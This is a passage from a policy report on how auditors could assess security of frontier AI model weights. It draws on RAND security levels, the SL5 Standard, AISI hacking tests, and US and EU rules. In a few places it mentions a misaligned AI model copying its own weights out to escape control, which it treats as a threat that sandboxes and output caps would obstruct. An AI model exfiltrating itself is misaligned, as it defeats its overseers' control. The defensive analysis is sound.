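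However, the result depends on what the auditor adopts as criteria. MDS-08 and MDS-09 are the only controls in the table whose specifications refer to models. The specification for LOG-07, for instance, requires a company to decide which system events to log, document the decision and carry it out. Weights come up only in the auditing steps, one of which checks that logs record access to training data or model weights. CSA also expects auditors to use professional judgment and adapt the steps. If the report uses only the specifications as criteria, a developer could meet LOG-07 with a well-documented list of events that leaves out access to weights. A careful auditor would probably object, but a reader should not have to depend on that. The criteria should include the auditing steps on weights.

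### Copying by an insider or a capable attacker

The most specific controls in the Model Security domain, checksums and signatures, deal with tampering rather than theft. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Both controls are useful against an attacker who secretly modifies a model to make it misbehave, but neither stops an attacker from copying it. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so its checksum still matches. A signature also stays valid on the copy, and a thief has no reason to check it.

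Protection against copying has to come from the controls on access, encryption, data loss and monitoring. These may not stop a researcher who loads a model's weights every day for work and decides to steal them. The researcher has passed a background check, signed the company's policy and has the right access for the role, and the logs record what looks like a normal session. The developer's best chance of stopping the theft is probably data-loss software, which may well block a transfer to a laptop. But the policy allows exceptions for legitimate large exports, and the researcher may know how to get one.

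Requiring two people to approve any access that could expose a full copy of the weights would make this theft much harder, because the researcher would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. The auditing guidelines have no such rule. The closest is CEK-15, under which the auditor checks that activating an encryption key takes approval from several people "where required." Under IAM-09, the auditor checks that nobody has access to both the raw training data and the production models, but a thief who has the finished model doesn't need the training data.

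Encryption in storage does not protect the weights from a capable outside attacker, such as a state's hackers, who breaks into a server running the model, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. The specification for CEK-03 covers data in use "where applicable," but none of its 12 auditing steps for model providers tests whether the weights stay encrypted in memory. The attacker would then have to move a very large file off the developer's network, but could send it in small pieces over several weeks through a connection that the developer allows. I&S-03, the network security control, restricts communications to authorized connections but does not cap how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Monitoring may catch the transfer if the developer has set its alert thresholds low enough.

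Penetration tests could expose weaknesses of this kind, because testers can try the same route. The AI-specific steps in TVM-07, however, cover inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data from a model; extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers; and evasion, in which an attacker fools a model with crafted inputs. An attacker can do all of these by sending the model queries, without access to the weight file. The developer should also match its general tests to the threats it faces, so those tests may well include theft from a server. But CSA does not set the testers' skill, time or budget, so a week's work by a small firm and a year-long effort by a team with a state's resources could both satisfy the control.

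The largest omission is that the auditing guidelines don't specify what sort of attacker a model provider should be able to withstand. Developers can adjust many controls to their own view of risk. They screen staff in proportion to "acceptable risk," review access at a frequency that suits their "organizational risk tolerance" (at least once a year) and set data-loss rules based on a risk assessment. Adding the matrix gives management less freedom than an ordinary SOC 2 examination does, since the developer can't skip logging or encryption altogether. But the developer still chooses which attackers to plan for.

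Some controls can work against weight security. BCR-09, on disaster response, includes a step to verify that the developer keeps geographically distributed copies of critical model files. This is sensible for a company that mainly fears losing its model in a fire, but for a frontier developer, every extra copy is another target for theft. The backup controls include encryption and access restrictions, so the conflict is manageable, but neither the developer nor the auditor has a rule for deciding how many copies are too many.

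CSA is not to blame for all of this, because the matrix has to work for both a startup that adapts a small model and a company with some of the most valuable weights in the world. Some model providers even give their weights away. A requirement strict enough for the frontier developer would be far too strict for the startup. The matrix probably works best as a base to which a frontier developer adds a few stricter criteria on who can read the weights, how many copies exist, how much data can leave and which attackers the defenses should withstand.

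### The planned Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has started work on stricter controls, though not specifically for weights. It announced a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI, with support from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), CSA planned to turn catastrophic scenarios into auditable controls by September 2026 and develop validation protocols by year-end. Pilot assessments and assessor training would follow in the first half of 2027, and the first public registry entries in the second half. The announcement did not include the text of any controls.

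The scenarios CSA named are loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behavior and other large-scale, irreversible consequences for society. Theft of a frontier model's weights could fit the last of these, but the emphasis on a system's behavior suggests that theft is not the main concern. However, a model that escaped human control might try to copy its own weights to outside machines, and a limit on how much data can leave the servers would obstruct both the model and a human thief. If CSA writes such a limit into the annex, auditors would have a requirement against copying weights, which the current matrix lacks.

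## RAND's security levels as a source of requirements

The Cloud Security Alliance lets each developer decide which attackers to plan for. RAND's 2024 report on model weights instead defined five classes of attackers and worked out what a developer would probably need to stop each one. It set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed measures for each. The lists are detailed enough for someone writing SOC 2 criteria to borrow from, although RAND did not write them for that purpose and AI has since changed what a low-budget attack can do.

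### From attackers to measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them eight senior security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists in national security. With their help it sorted attacks by the resources behind them, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Every security level corresponds to one class:

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop | RAND's examples |
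|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
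| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels: one "could plausibly" claim that such a system would stop these operations.

The report then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, in nine categories. They range from familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and weak passwords, to bribery, listening devices, an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts also scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, as a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against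 an average technology company.

These scores largely determine which measures go in each level. RAND puts a measure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector that the measure counters. For example, if only the top two classes scored above 1 for stealing data by picking up a machine's electromagnetic signals, the measures against this would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for the bottom three classes but not for the top two, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, so not every entry follows from a score.

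A developer can't make up for a gap in one category with extra effort in another. RAND gives the example of a system whose security is comprehensive except for a less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere, which a thief would take instead. A report that a developer had met 90% of the measures would therefore mean very little unless it named the missing ones.

### What SL3 and SL4 require

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good industry practice, and SL2 leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At the other end, RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. That leaves SL3 and SL4 as the natural candidates for an examination. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The main additions are these:

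| Area | SL3 | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that run nothing less secure | Storage that is physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections |
| Access to the weights | Only through software interfaces that make copying difficult | Interfaces on specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code |
| Weights in use | No added encryption measure | Confidential computing, when available: the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code |
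| Buildings | At least two locked or guarded entrances on every route to the machines, with frequent sweeps for intruders and devices | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval, and phones and laptops stay out |
| Monitoring | Automatic detection of unusual activity, plus manual checks of samples | Logs that the hardware protects from editing, and an alert for any communication outside known patterns |
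| Staff | Extensive screening every six months for people with access | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel |
| Testing | An elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the code | A team with experience of foreign intelligence services, and regular attempts to smuggle data out |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attacks |
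| Government standards | Measures from NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | Controls equal to those of FedRAMP High |

RAND states some of these measures precisely enough to reuse. At SL3, it allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. It rules out permanent access for anyone and all access for third-party services. An auditor could count the names on each of the three access lists and compare the totals with the limits, which is a much clearer test than whether access suits each person's role.

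SL3 also has the rule on copying that the AI Controls Matrix lacks. Several people must approve each full copy of the weights, and one of them must be a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. They approve a set number of copies in advance, the copies stay within the access control system, and the developer monitors and records the process.

Both levels also require what RAND calls independent security layers, meaning layers that the security team believes would hold even if every other layer failed completely. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This is unusually strict, because most companies would conclude that the system worked if a second defense stopped a breach.

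The limits on output are the hardest to reuse, although they look the most exact. At SL3, RAND suggests that the interface for running arbitrary code should output less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware such as a bandwidth-limited cable caps output across all connections from a protected setup at perhaps 5% a year. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 250 words of English text per second, enough for a few researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot.

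A developer could get around this by treating each server as a separate protected setup with its own cap, since RAND allows a setup to be a single device. But an attacker who controlled 20 such servers could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within a year. Any criterion based on this measure has to specify whether the cap applies to each setup or to all of them together.

RAND's example limits for SL3 are not quite consistent with each other. It proposes a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. With a one-terabyte model, a single researcher could take out 1.2% a year, which is already over the suggested limit, and 50 compromised accounts could take out 60%. RAND also recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief can store each number less precisely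 or take only part of the model. On that assumption, the 50 accounts could take out a useful copy within two months. RAND offers these figures as illustrations and calls for more research on the SL4 threshold, so anyone writing criteria should recalculate the limits for current models.

### A claim about attackers and a list of measures

Each security level combines a claim about which attackers would probably fail to steal the weights with a list of the measures that RAND's experts considered the minimum for that result. For SL3, the attackers are a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. "The company is at SL3" can mean either that these attackers would probably fail or that the company has the listed measures in place. An auditor is in a good position to check only whether the measures are in place.

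The press described the grades that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received in December 2026 as claims about attackers. An auditor who tested the SL3 list would report only that the developer had these measures and that they worked for a year. To conclude that a syndicate would fail, a reader also has to rely on the judgment of RAND's experts that these measures would stop one.

According to RAND, the experts largely agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A clean opinion on the SL4 list would therefore be good evidence about the measures but rather weak evidence about what would happen if an intelligence agency attacked.

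The experts disagreed most about some of the measures that are easiest to test. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, and others found such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Output limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate." Supporters saw them as an extremely useful defense with little disruption to legitimate work, and critics saw them as both ineffective and harmful to it. People drafting criteria will naturally prefer measures with numbers, but being easy to audit doesn't make a threshold right. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, but RAND did not yet consider it ready for production use in mid-2024.

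A system that would "probably" defeat any one attack may still fail against a series of them. If ten attacks are independent and the system has a 90% chance of defeating each, it has only about a 35% chance of defeating all ten. RAND warns of this effect in its scores for attack vectors, and it matters most for a valuable target that several groups want to steal from.

Some measures on the lists test the claim more directly. At SL3, the outside team gets employee credentials, the source code and enough money for complicated attacks. At SL4, software inside the protected setup continually attempts to connect to the internet, and people look for creative ways to get data out. An auditor could confirm that these tests took place, the testers had the required resources and the developer fixed the problems they found. A state might still succeed where an elite team failed, but the team's failure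 is better evidence of security than a complete set of policies.

### What RAND says about using its lists as a standard

RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." It expects to correct them and wants them to inform a security team's decisions without overriding the team's judgment. The best setup for a particular organization may differ from the list. Where RAND refers to government standards, it repeats that it is borrowing the measures and not the assessment process that goes with them.

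RAND also gives one of the better arguments for a common list of requirements. General frameworks increasingly let each organization define its own, so organizations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of good security. RAND finds this reasonable when a company is risking only its own money, but not when society bears the risk. It therefore makes its benchmarks more prescriptive, though it admits that a rigid list can distract a company from its actual needs.

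RAND's lists can be a source of requirements despite its caveats, but those caveats rule out attaching the SL3 list unchanged to a SOC 2 report and presenting the result as RAND's standard. Whoever writes the requirements has to choose the measures, decide what to require wherever RAND says "for example", define what counts as an equivalent and take responsibility for the outcome. They also need RAND's permission to reuse the lists commercially.

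A list of security requirements is only part of what makes companies comply. In a separate report on compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identifies four essential elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The requirements could draw on the benchmarks, and an auditor could do the verification, but neither would provide enforcement, because neither gives anyone the power to act on a bad report.

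RAND took a similar position when it extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and propose five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker. They call the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive." It describes what a developer would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and the developer decides which insights deserve protection.

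Making requirements depend on the class of attacker is sensible in a guide, but such requirements can't serve as audit criteria until someone specifies the class. If the developer may choose, it can pick a weak attacker, which is the same problem as in an ordinary SOC 2 examination. The criteria should therefore set the security level, and the auditor should state it in the opinion.

The newer report also shows that a developer could meet every weight-security requirement and still have its algorithms stolen. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival who stole those algorithms could train its own model far more cheaply. A cap on output does almost nothing to prevent this, because an employee can pass on some insights in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich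 and colleagues' central principle is instead compartmentalization, which limits how many people and places hold a complete insight.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) rewrites RAND's top level, SL5, as an overlay on the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay keeps the wording of existing controls, fills in the details that NIST leaves open and adds guidance for one kind of system. Thiergart, Tzfati and their colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from those developers. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to have followed by early December.

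The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of NIST's families. Control SC-29 is the best example of the format. NIST asks an organization to use a diverse set of technologies for components of its choice. The overlay specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, and requires at least two of them, from different suppliers, one after the other on every connection. An auditor would know exactly what to look for, and an attacker who found a flaw in one supplier's product would still have to get past the other.

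Control AC-3(2), on dual authorization, is less complete. NIST lets the developer choose which actions need dual authorization, and the overlay adds that developers should emphasize operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. The overlay also requires one approver of any weight operation to be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest of five tiers of vetting. These additions remove much of the developer's discretion, but the developer still writes the list of actions.

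Thiergart and colleagues deliberately left much out of their draft. They started with measures such as secure buildings, specialized chips and staff vetting because these take years to prepare. Most ordinary controls will come from Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline, which they will map to SL5 in later revisions. Until then, a developer could meet all 43 controls in the draft and still have a very poor process for installing software updates, so nobody should use the draft alone as a complete set of criteria.

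The draft also requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the areas with the weights, but it does not set the limit. It leaves for later any measures specifically against misaligned AI models, which might try to copy themselves out. A developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a facility meets the standard, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An independent examination could help, provided the auditor brought in specialists on secure facilities.

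The network design is a bigger problem for a SOC 2 examination in particular. The draft SL5 standard prohibits any connection to outside networks, so nothing inside the SL5 network is open to the public. The draft is meant mainly for a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A SOC 2 report covers a service to customers, and this internal use doesn't provide one. A stand-alone examination would suit the draft much better.

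A company that sells access to its model needs a different design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities built to run trained models. They divide the system into strictly separate parts and use links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software.

The SL5 Standard builds on government baselines, not on RAND's middle levels, so it has no companion volumes for SL3 or SL4. Anyone writing criteria for those levels would probably have to start from RAND's lists. The overlay format is still worth copying because it separates NIST's wording from the new author's decisions.

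### How AI changes the attacker classes

RAND classifies attackers by their resources. Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Ranking attackers this way assumes that skill is expensive, but AI now provides some skills for very little money.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had completed AISI's hardest network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never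 succeeded. This network has stronger security controls than the April one, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack on a frontier developer would be. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. This last difference matters less for weight theft, because a thief who copied the weights would also have a model without the developer's safeguards and could use it to help steal the next model.

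Other evidence suggests that well-defended systems remain difficult to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones. OpenAI nevertheless said after preliminary tests that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability for Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. In response to the AISI result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations need to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

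RAND assigns each measure to the lowest level whose attackers can feasibly carry out the attack it counters. If AI lets a small criminal group do something that only a state could do in 2024, the measure against it moves to a lower level. For example, RAND requires four independent layers at SL4 because it expects states to have many unknown software flaws they can use. Once a criminal group can easily find such flaws, two layers may no longer be enough for SL3. A developer could then meet every 2024 requirement for SL3 and still be unable to stop the attackers that SL3 describes.

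The change affects some attacks more than others. Only 15 of RAND's 38 attack vectors fall into the four categories it treats as digital security, such as running unauthorized code and stealing passwords, and the AISI test concerns attacks of this kind. A model that can break into a network for $168 can't bribe an engineer in person or walk into a data center. A criminal group with such a model would therefore resemble a state in its digital attacks but not in its other attacks, and a single scale can't express that difference. RAND's experts had also agreed most about what the weaker attackers could do, and AI has now made those judgments less certain.

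How quickly weaker attackers get such models depends partly on how far models with downloadable weights trail the best ones. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and smaller in its later tests, though it cautions that the pattern may not hold for the newest jumps in capability. If a committee takes two years to write criteria, the attackers they describe could easily be out of date. The criteria should at least date the description and specify what the attacker can do, since the abilities implied by a label like "cybercrime syndicate" will change each year.

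Measures that do not depend on the attacker's skill should stay useful longest. RAND's SL3 list gives developers up to seven days to install critical security updates on production systems, which seems too long if an AI model can get through a network in an afternoon. By contrast, a cable that carries only 1.6 kilobytes a second limits how fast any attacker can copy the weights out, however skilled. But this measure relies on the weights being very large, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

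## Government requirements for protecting weights

Governments can require developers to take security measures that RAND can only recommend. By December 2026, California and New York had passed laws that mention weight security, the European Union had a voluntary code of practice that developers could sign, and US agencies had published guidance and drafts. The EU's code is the most usable source of criteria for an examiner, and the laws contain the least detail.

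### State laws in California and New York

California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which train models with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

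The bill sets this goal but prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could give this explanation by promising everything on RAND's SL3 list, or by writing only that it restricts access to its weights and watches for unusual transfers.

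However, the law does hold each developer to what it wrote. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and so does one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A promise about weights in the framework therefore has legal force that the same promise in a blog post may lack. An auditor's tests would also be useful evidence that a developer had reasonable grounds for its statements. (An opinion that the developer had complied with the law itself would fall under the compliance attestation standard.)

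A published framework would be awkward to use as examination criteria, even if its commitments are specific. The developer can change it during the year if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a 12-month examination might have to apply two versions, one weaker than the other. The developer can also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and its weight-security practices are an obvious candidate for redaction. It must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But criteria must be available to the people who rely on an auditor's report, so the report would need to restate whatever the developer had removed.

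SB 53 does not require an outside check of weight security. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

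Another difficulty is that the section does not define "unreleased." The word could refer to weights that the developer has not published, including those behind a commercial chatbot, or only to models that the developer has not yet put on the market, which would exclude the chatbot. The first reading fits the purpose better, since a stolen copy is equally useful to a thief whether or not the model is on sale. Both readings cover models still in training, which are usually outside the boundary of a SOC 2 examination. Criteria based on SB 53 should specify which reading applies.

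New York's RAISE Act adds almost nothing to California's requirements for protecting weights. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments align the act with California's law. According to the summary in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the clause on weights repeats California's wording.

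New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The department could perhaps use its authority to list measures for protecting weights, or to ask for an independent report on them.

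### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how a company can do this. Signing is voluntary, and the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

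In Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release are acceptable. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

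The exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little from a model that is worse than a freely available one. But it means the set of protected models can shrink during an examination. If another company publishes a better model in June, the developer may stop protecting its older one, and the auditor has to know the date the requirement ended. The developer should still be careful about relaxing controls on any system that also holds newer weights.

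#### Which attackers the Code covers

Each signatory must define a Security Goal specifying the attackers that its defenses should withstand. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and reflect the current and likely future capabilities of the signatory's models.

The Code's requirement goes further than SB 53's and resembles RAND's SL3, the level for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders. But non-state threats range from amateurs to well-funded criminal groups, and the Code does not specify a level of skill. It also does not name foreign states, which count only if the developer expects them to attack. Anthropic's August risk report already excludes some state attackers. An auditor using the Code should quote the developer's Security Goal in the opinion, because two developers could satisfy Commitment 6 with very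 different goals.

#### What the measures require

The details are in Appendix 4, which pairs each objective with one or more measures. For example, the objective of accountability for every stored copy comes with a secure internal registry of the devices and locations that hold weights. These are the measures most relevant to theft:

| Purpose | Measure in Appendix 4 | What the developer still decides |
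|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the weights are | A registry of all devices and locations that store them | How often to check the registry against the actual systems |
| Preventing copies on unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts for such copying | How quickly staff respond to an alert |
| Protecting weights in storage and transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a dedicated security chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
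| Protecting weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and confidential computing | When confidential computing is "appropriate" |
| Restricting access | Explicit authorization of people and software, multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months | Who needs access |
| Limiting leaks through software | A security review of every interface that reaches the weights, and limits on output | The size of the limits |
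| Guarding against insiders | Background checks, staff training and a limit on how many people have less restricted access | The number of people |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines | How strong the isolation must be |
| Testing the defenses | Red-teaming (simulated attacks), bug bounties and integrity tests of staff | The frequency of the tests and the testers' resources |

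An auditor could test several of these measures with few changes, for example by checking whether the registry includes a given server and whether records show that the six-monthly access check took place. Other measures lack a number where one matters most. A developer could meet a requirement to limit how many people work directly with its weights by setting the limit at 2,000 or at 20. RAND's SL3 list gives figures for both access and output, which someone writing criteria could use here.

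Appendix 4 also does not require several people to approve a copy of the weights, although RAND includes this rule at SL3. It does list confidential computing as a measure for any signatory, where appropriate, while RAND introduces it only at SL4. The Code also treats a model that tries to copy or sabotage itself as an insider threat.

Developers may replace any measure in Appendix 4 with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and they may introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. Both provisions suit a regulator that can question the developer, but they complicate an examination. If the auditor uses the measures as criteria, a developer with a valid alternative fails. If the auditor uses only the objectives, the criteria become both demanding and vague, because an objective such as preventing unauthorized access to weights in use does not specify how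 much protection is enough. The criteria would have to include the measures, the conditions for an alternative, and the date by which each measure must be in place.

#### What the Code accepts from outsiders

Appendix 4 calls for regular security reviews by an independent external party "if internal expertise is inadequate." A frontier developer with a large security team can easily conclude that its expertise is adequate. The Code is stricter about evaluations of what a model can do. For these, signatories must use qualified external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find any evaluators after an early search.

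Even so, a signatory that chose to have an examination would probably have to include the auditor's report on weight security in its Model Report. Signatories write this report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the EU market. The Model Report must include any available reports from independent security reviews under Appendix 4, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

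The European Commission also asks signatories to describe how their measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on securing weights. A SOC 2 report with criteria drawn from RAND's lists could therefore support this part of the Model Report, which would otherwise rest on the developer's own account. If the developer replaced some of the Code's measures, the auditor's tests could also help justify the replacements.

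The schedule for SOC 2 examinations may not match the Code's reporting schedule. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time a model goes on sale, though it can arrive up to 15 business days later, whereas a type 2 examination covers the previous several months. If a developer's examination period ended in June and it released a new model in September, the auditor's report would cover the controls around earlier models, and the developer would have to explain whether it had stored the new weights under the same controls. The Code also requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, so an annual examination would often be out of date by the second Model Report.

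### Guidance and drafts from government agencies

The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, together with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hardening the interfaces that give access to model weights, protecting the storage hardware where feasible and isolating that storage aggressively, for instance in a separate enclave. It also recommends having outside experts audit and penetration-test a system before it goes into use.

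The agencies wrote this guidance for organizations that run someone else's AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud. It fits a bank running a licensed model on its own servers better than it fits the company that trained the model. The advice on storage would also suit a frontier developer, but it sets no limits on researchers who need the weights every day. An auditor would also need a definition of the "aggressive" isolation the guidance calls for.

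#### NIST AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) deals with the developers themselves. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released it as a second public draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST's website still called them a draft in October 2026.

Objective 3 of the draft advises developers to protect a model from unauthorized access "if necessary." It recommends that they first assess who might try to steal the model, how sophisticated those attackers are, and what insiders could do, using red teams to test the defenses where relevant. They should then adopt security practices in proportion to the risk. The draft's examples include protecting against the removal of large amounts of data and either limiting internal access to weights or requiring two-party control.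 A developer could therefore choose access limits and never require a second approver.

NIST goes further than the other agencies on what should happen if security is poor. It says a developer that relies on a model's confidentiality to prevent misuse should develop the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns of a higher risk, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. This would be a powerful criterion, but someone would have to decide what "sufficiently" means, and a company under commercial pressure is not the best judge.

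The definition of unauthorized access could also cause trouble in an examination. In a footnote, NIST says the term generally refers to a breach by someone with no granted access to the system, whereas unauthorized use means misusing legitimate access. Under a literal reading, a researcher who has legitimate access to the weights and sells a copy has committed unauthorized use, so the theft would fall outside Objective 3. NIST evidently did not intend this, because it tells developers to consider insiders under that same objective. Anyone who borrows from the draft should still rewrite the definition.

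AI 800-1 encourages outside auditors and expects them to help define standards for managing misuse risk. But it points them particularly to Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6, which concern assessing risks and safeguarding a model's use, and not to Objective 3. The draft does recommend Objective 3 to cloud providers, which matters because developers often keep weights on rented machines. If a frontier developer's SOC 2 report excluded its cloud host's controls, as METR's does, it might not cover the buildings where the weights are stored.

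#### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is also preparing overlays of its SP 800-53 catalogue for AI systems. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. As of that date, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST planned overlays for five situations, including security controls for developers, and intended to cover weights among other components.

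NIST could write an overlay for AI developers that settles the details SP 800-53 leaves to each company. For instance, it could specify that dual authorization applies to every copy of the weights.

But NIST has not yet published this overlay. The project page offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications or assesses borrowers (NIST, 2026), and a frontier developer's concerns are rather different. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developer overlay would link SP 800-53 controls to an existing NIST guide on secure software development and to AI 800-1. If it inherits the wording of AI 800-1, it could be just as general unless NIST sets specific values.

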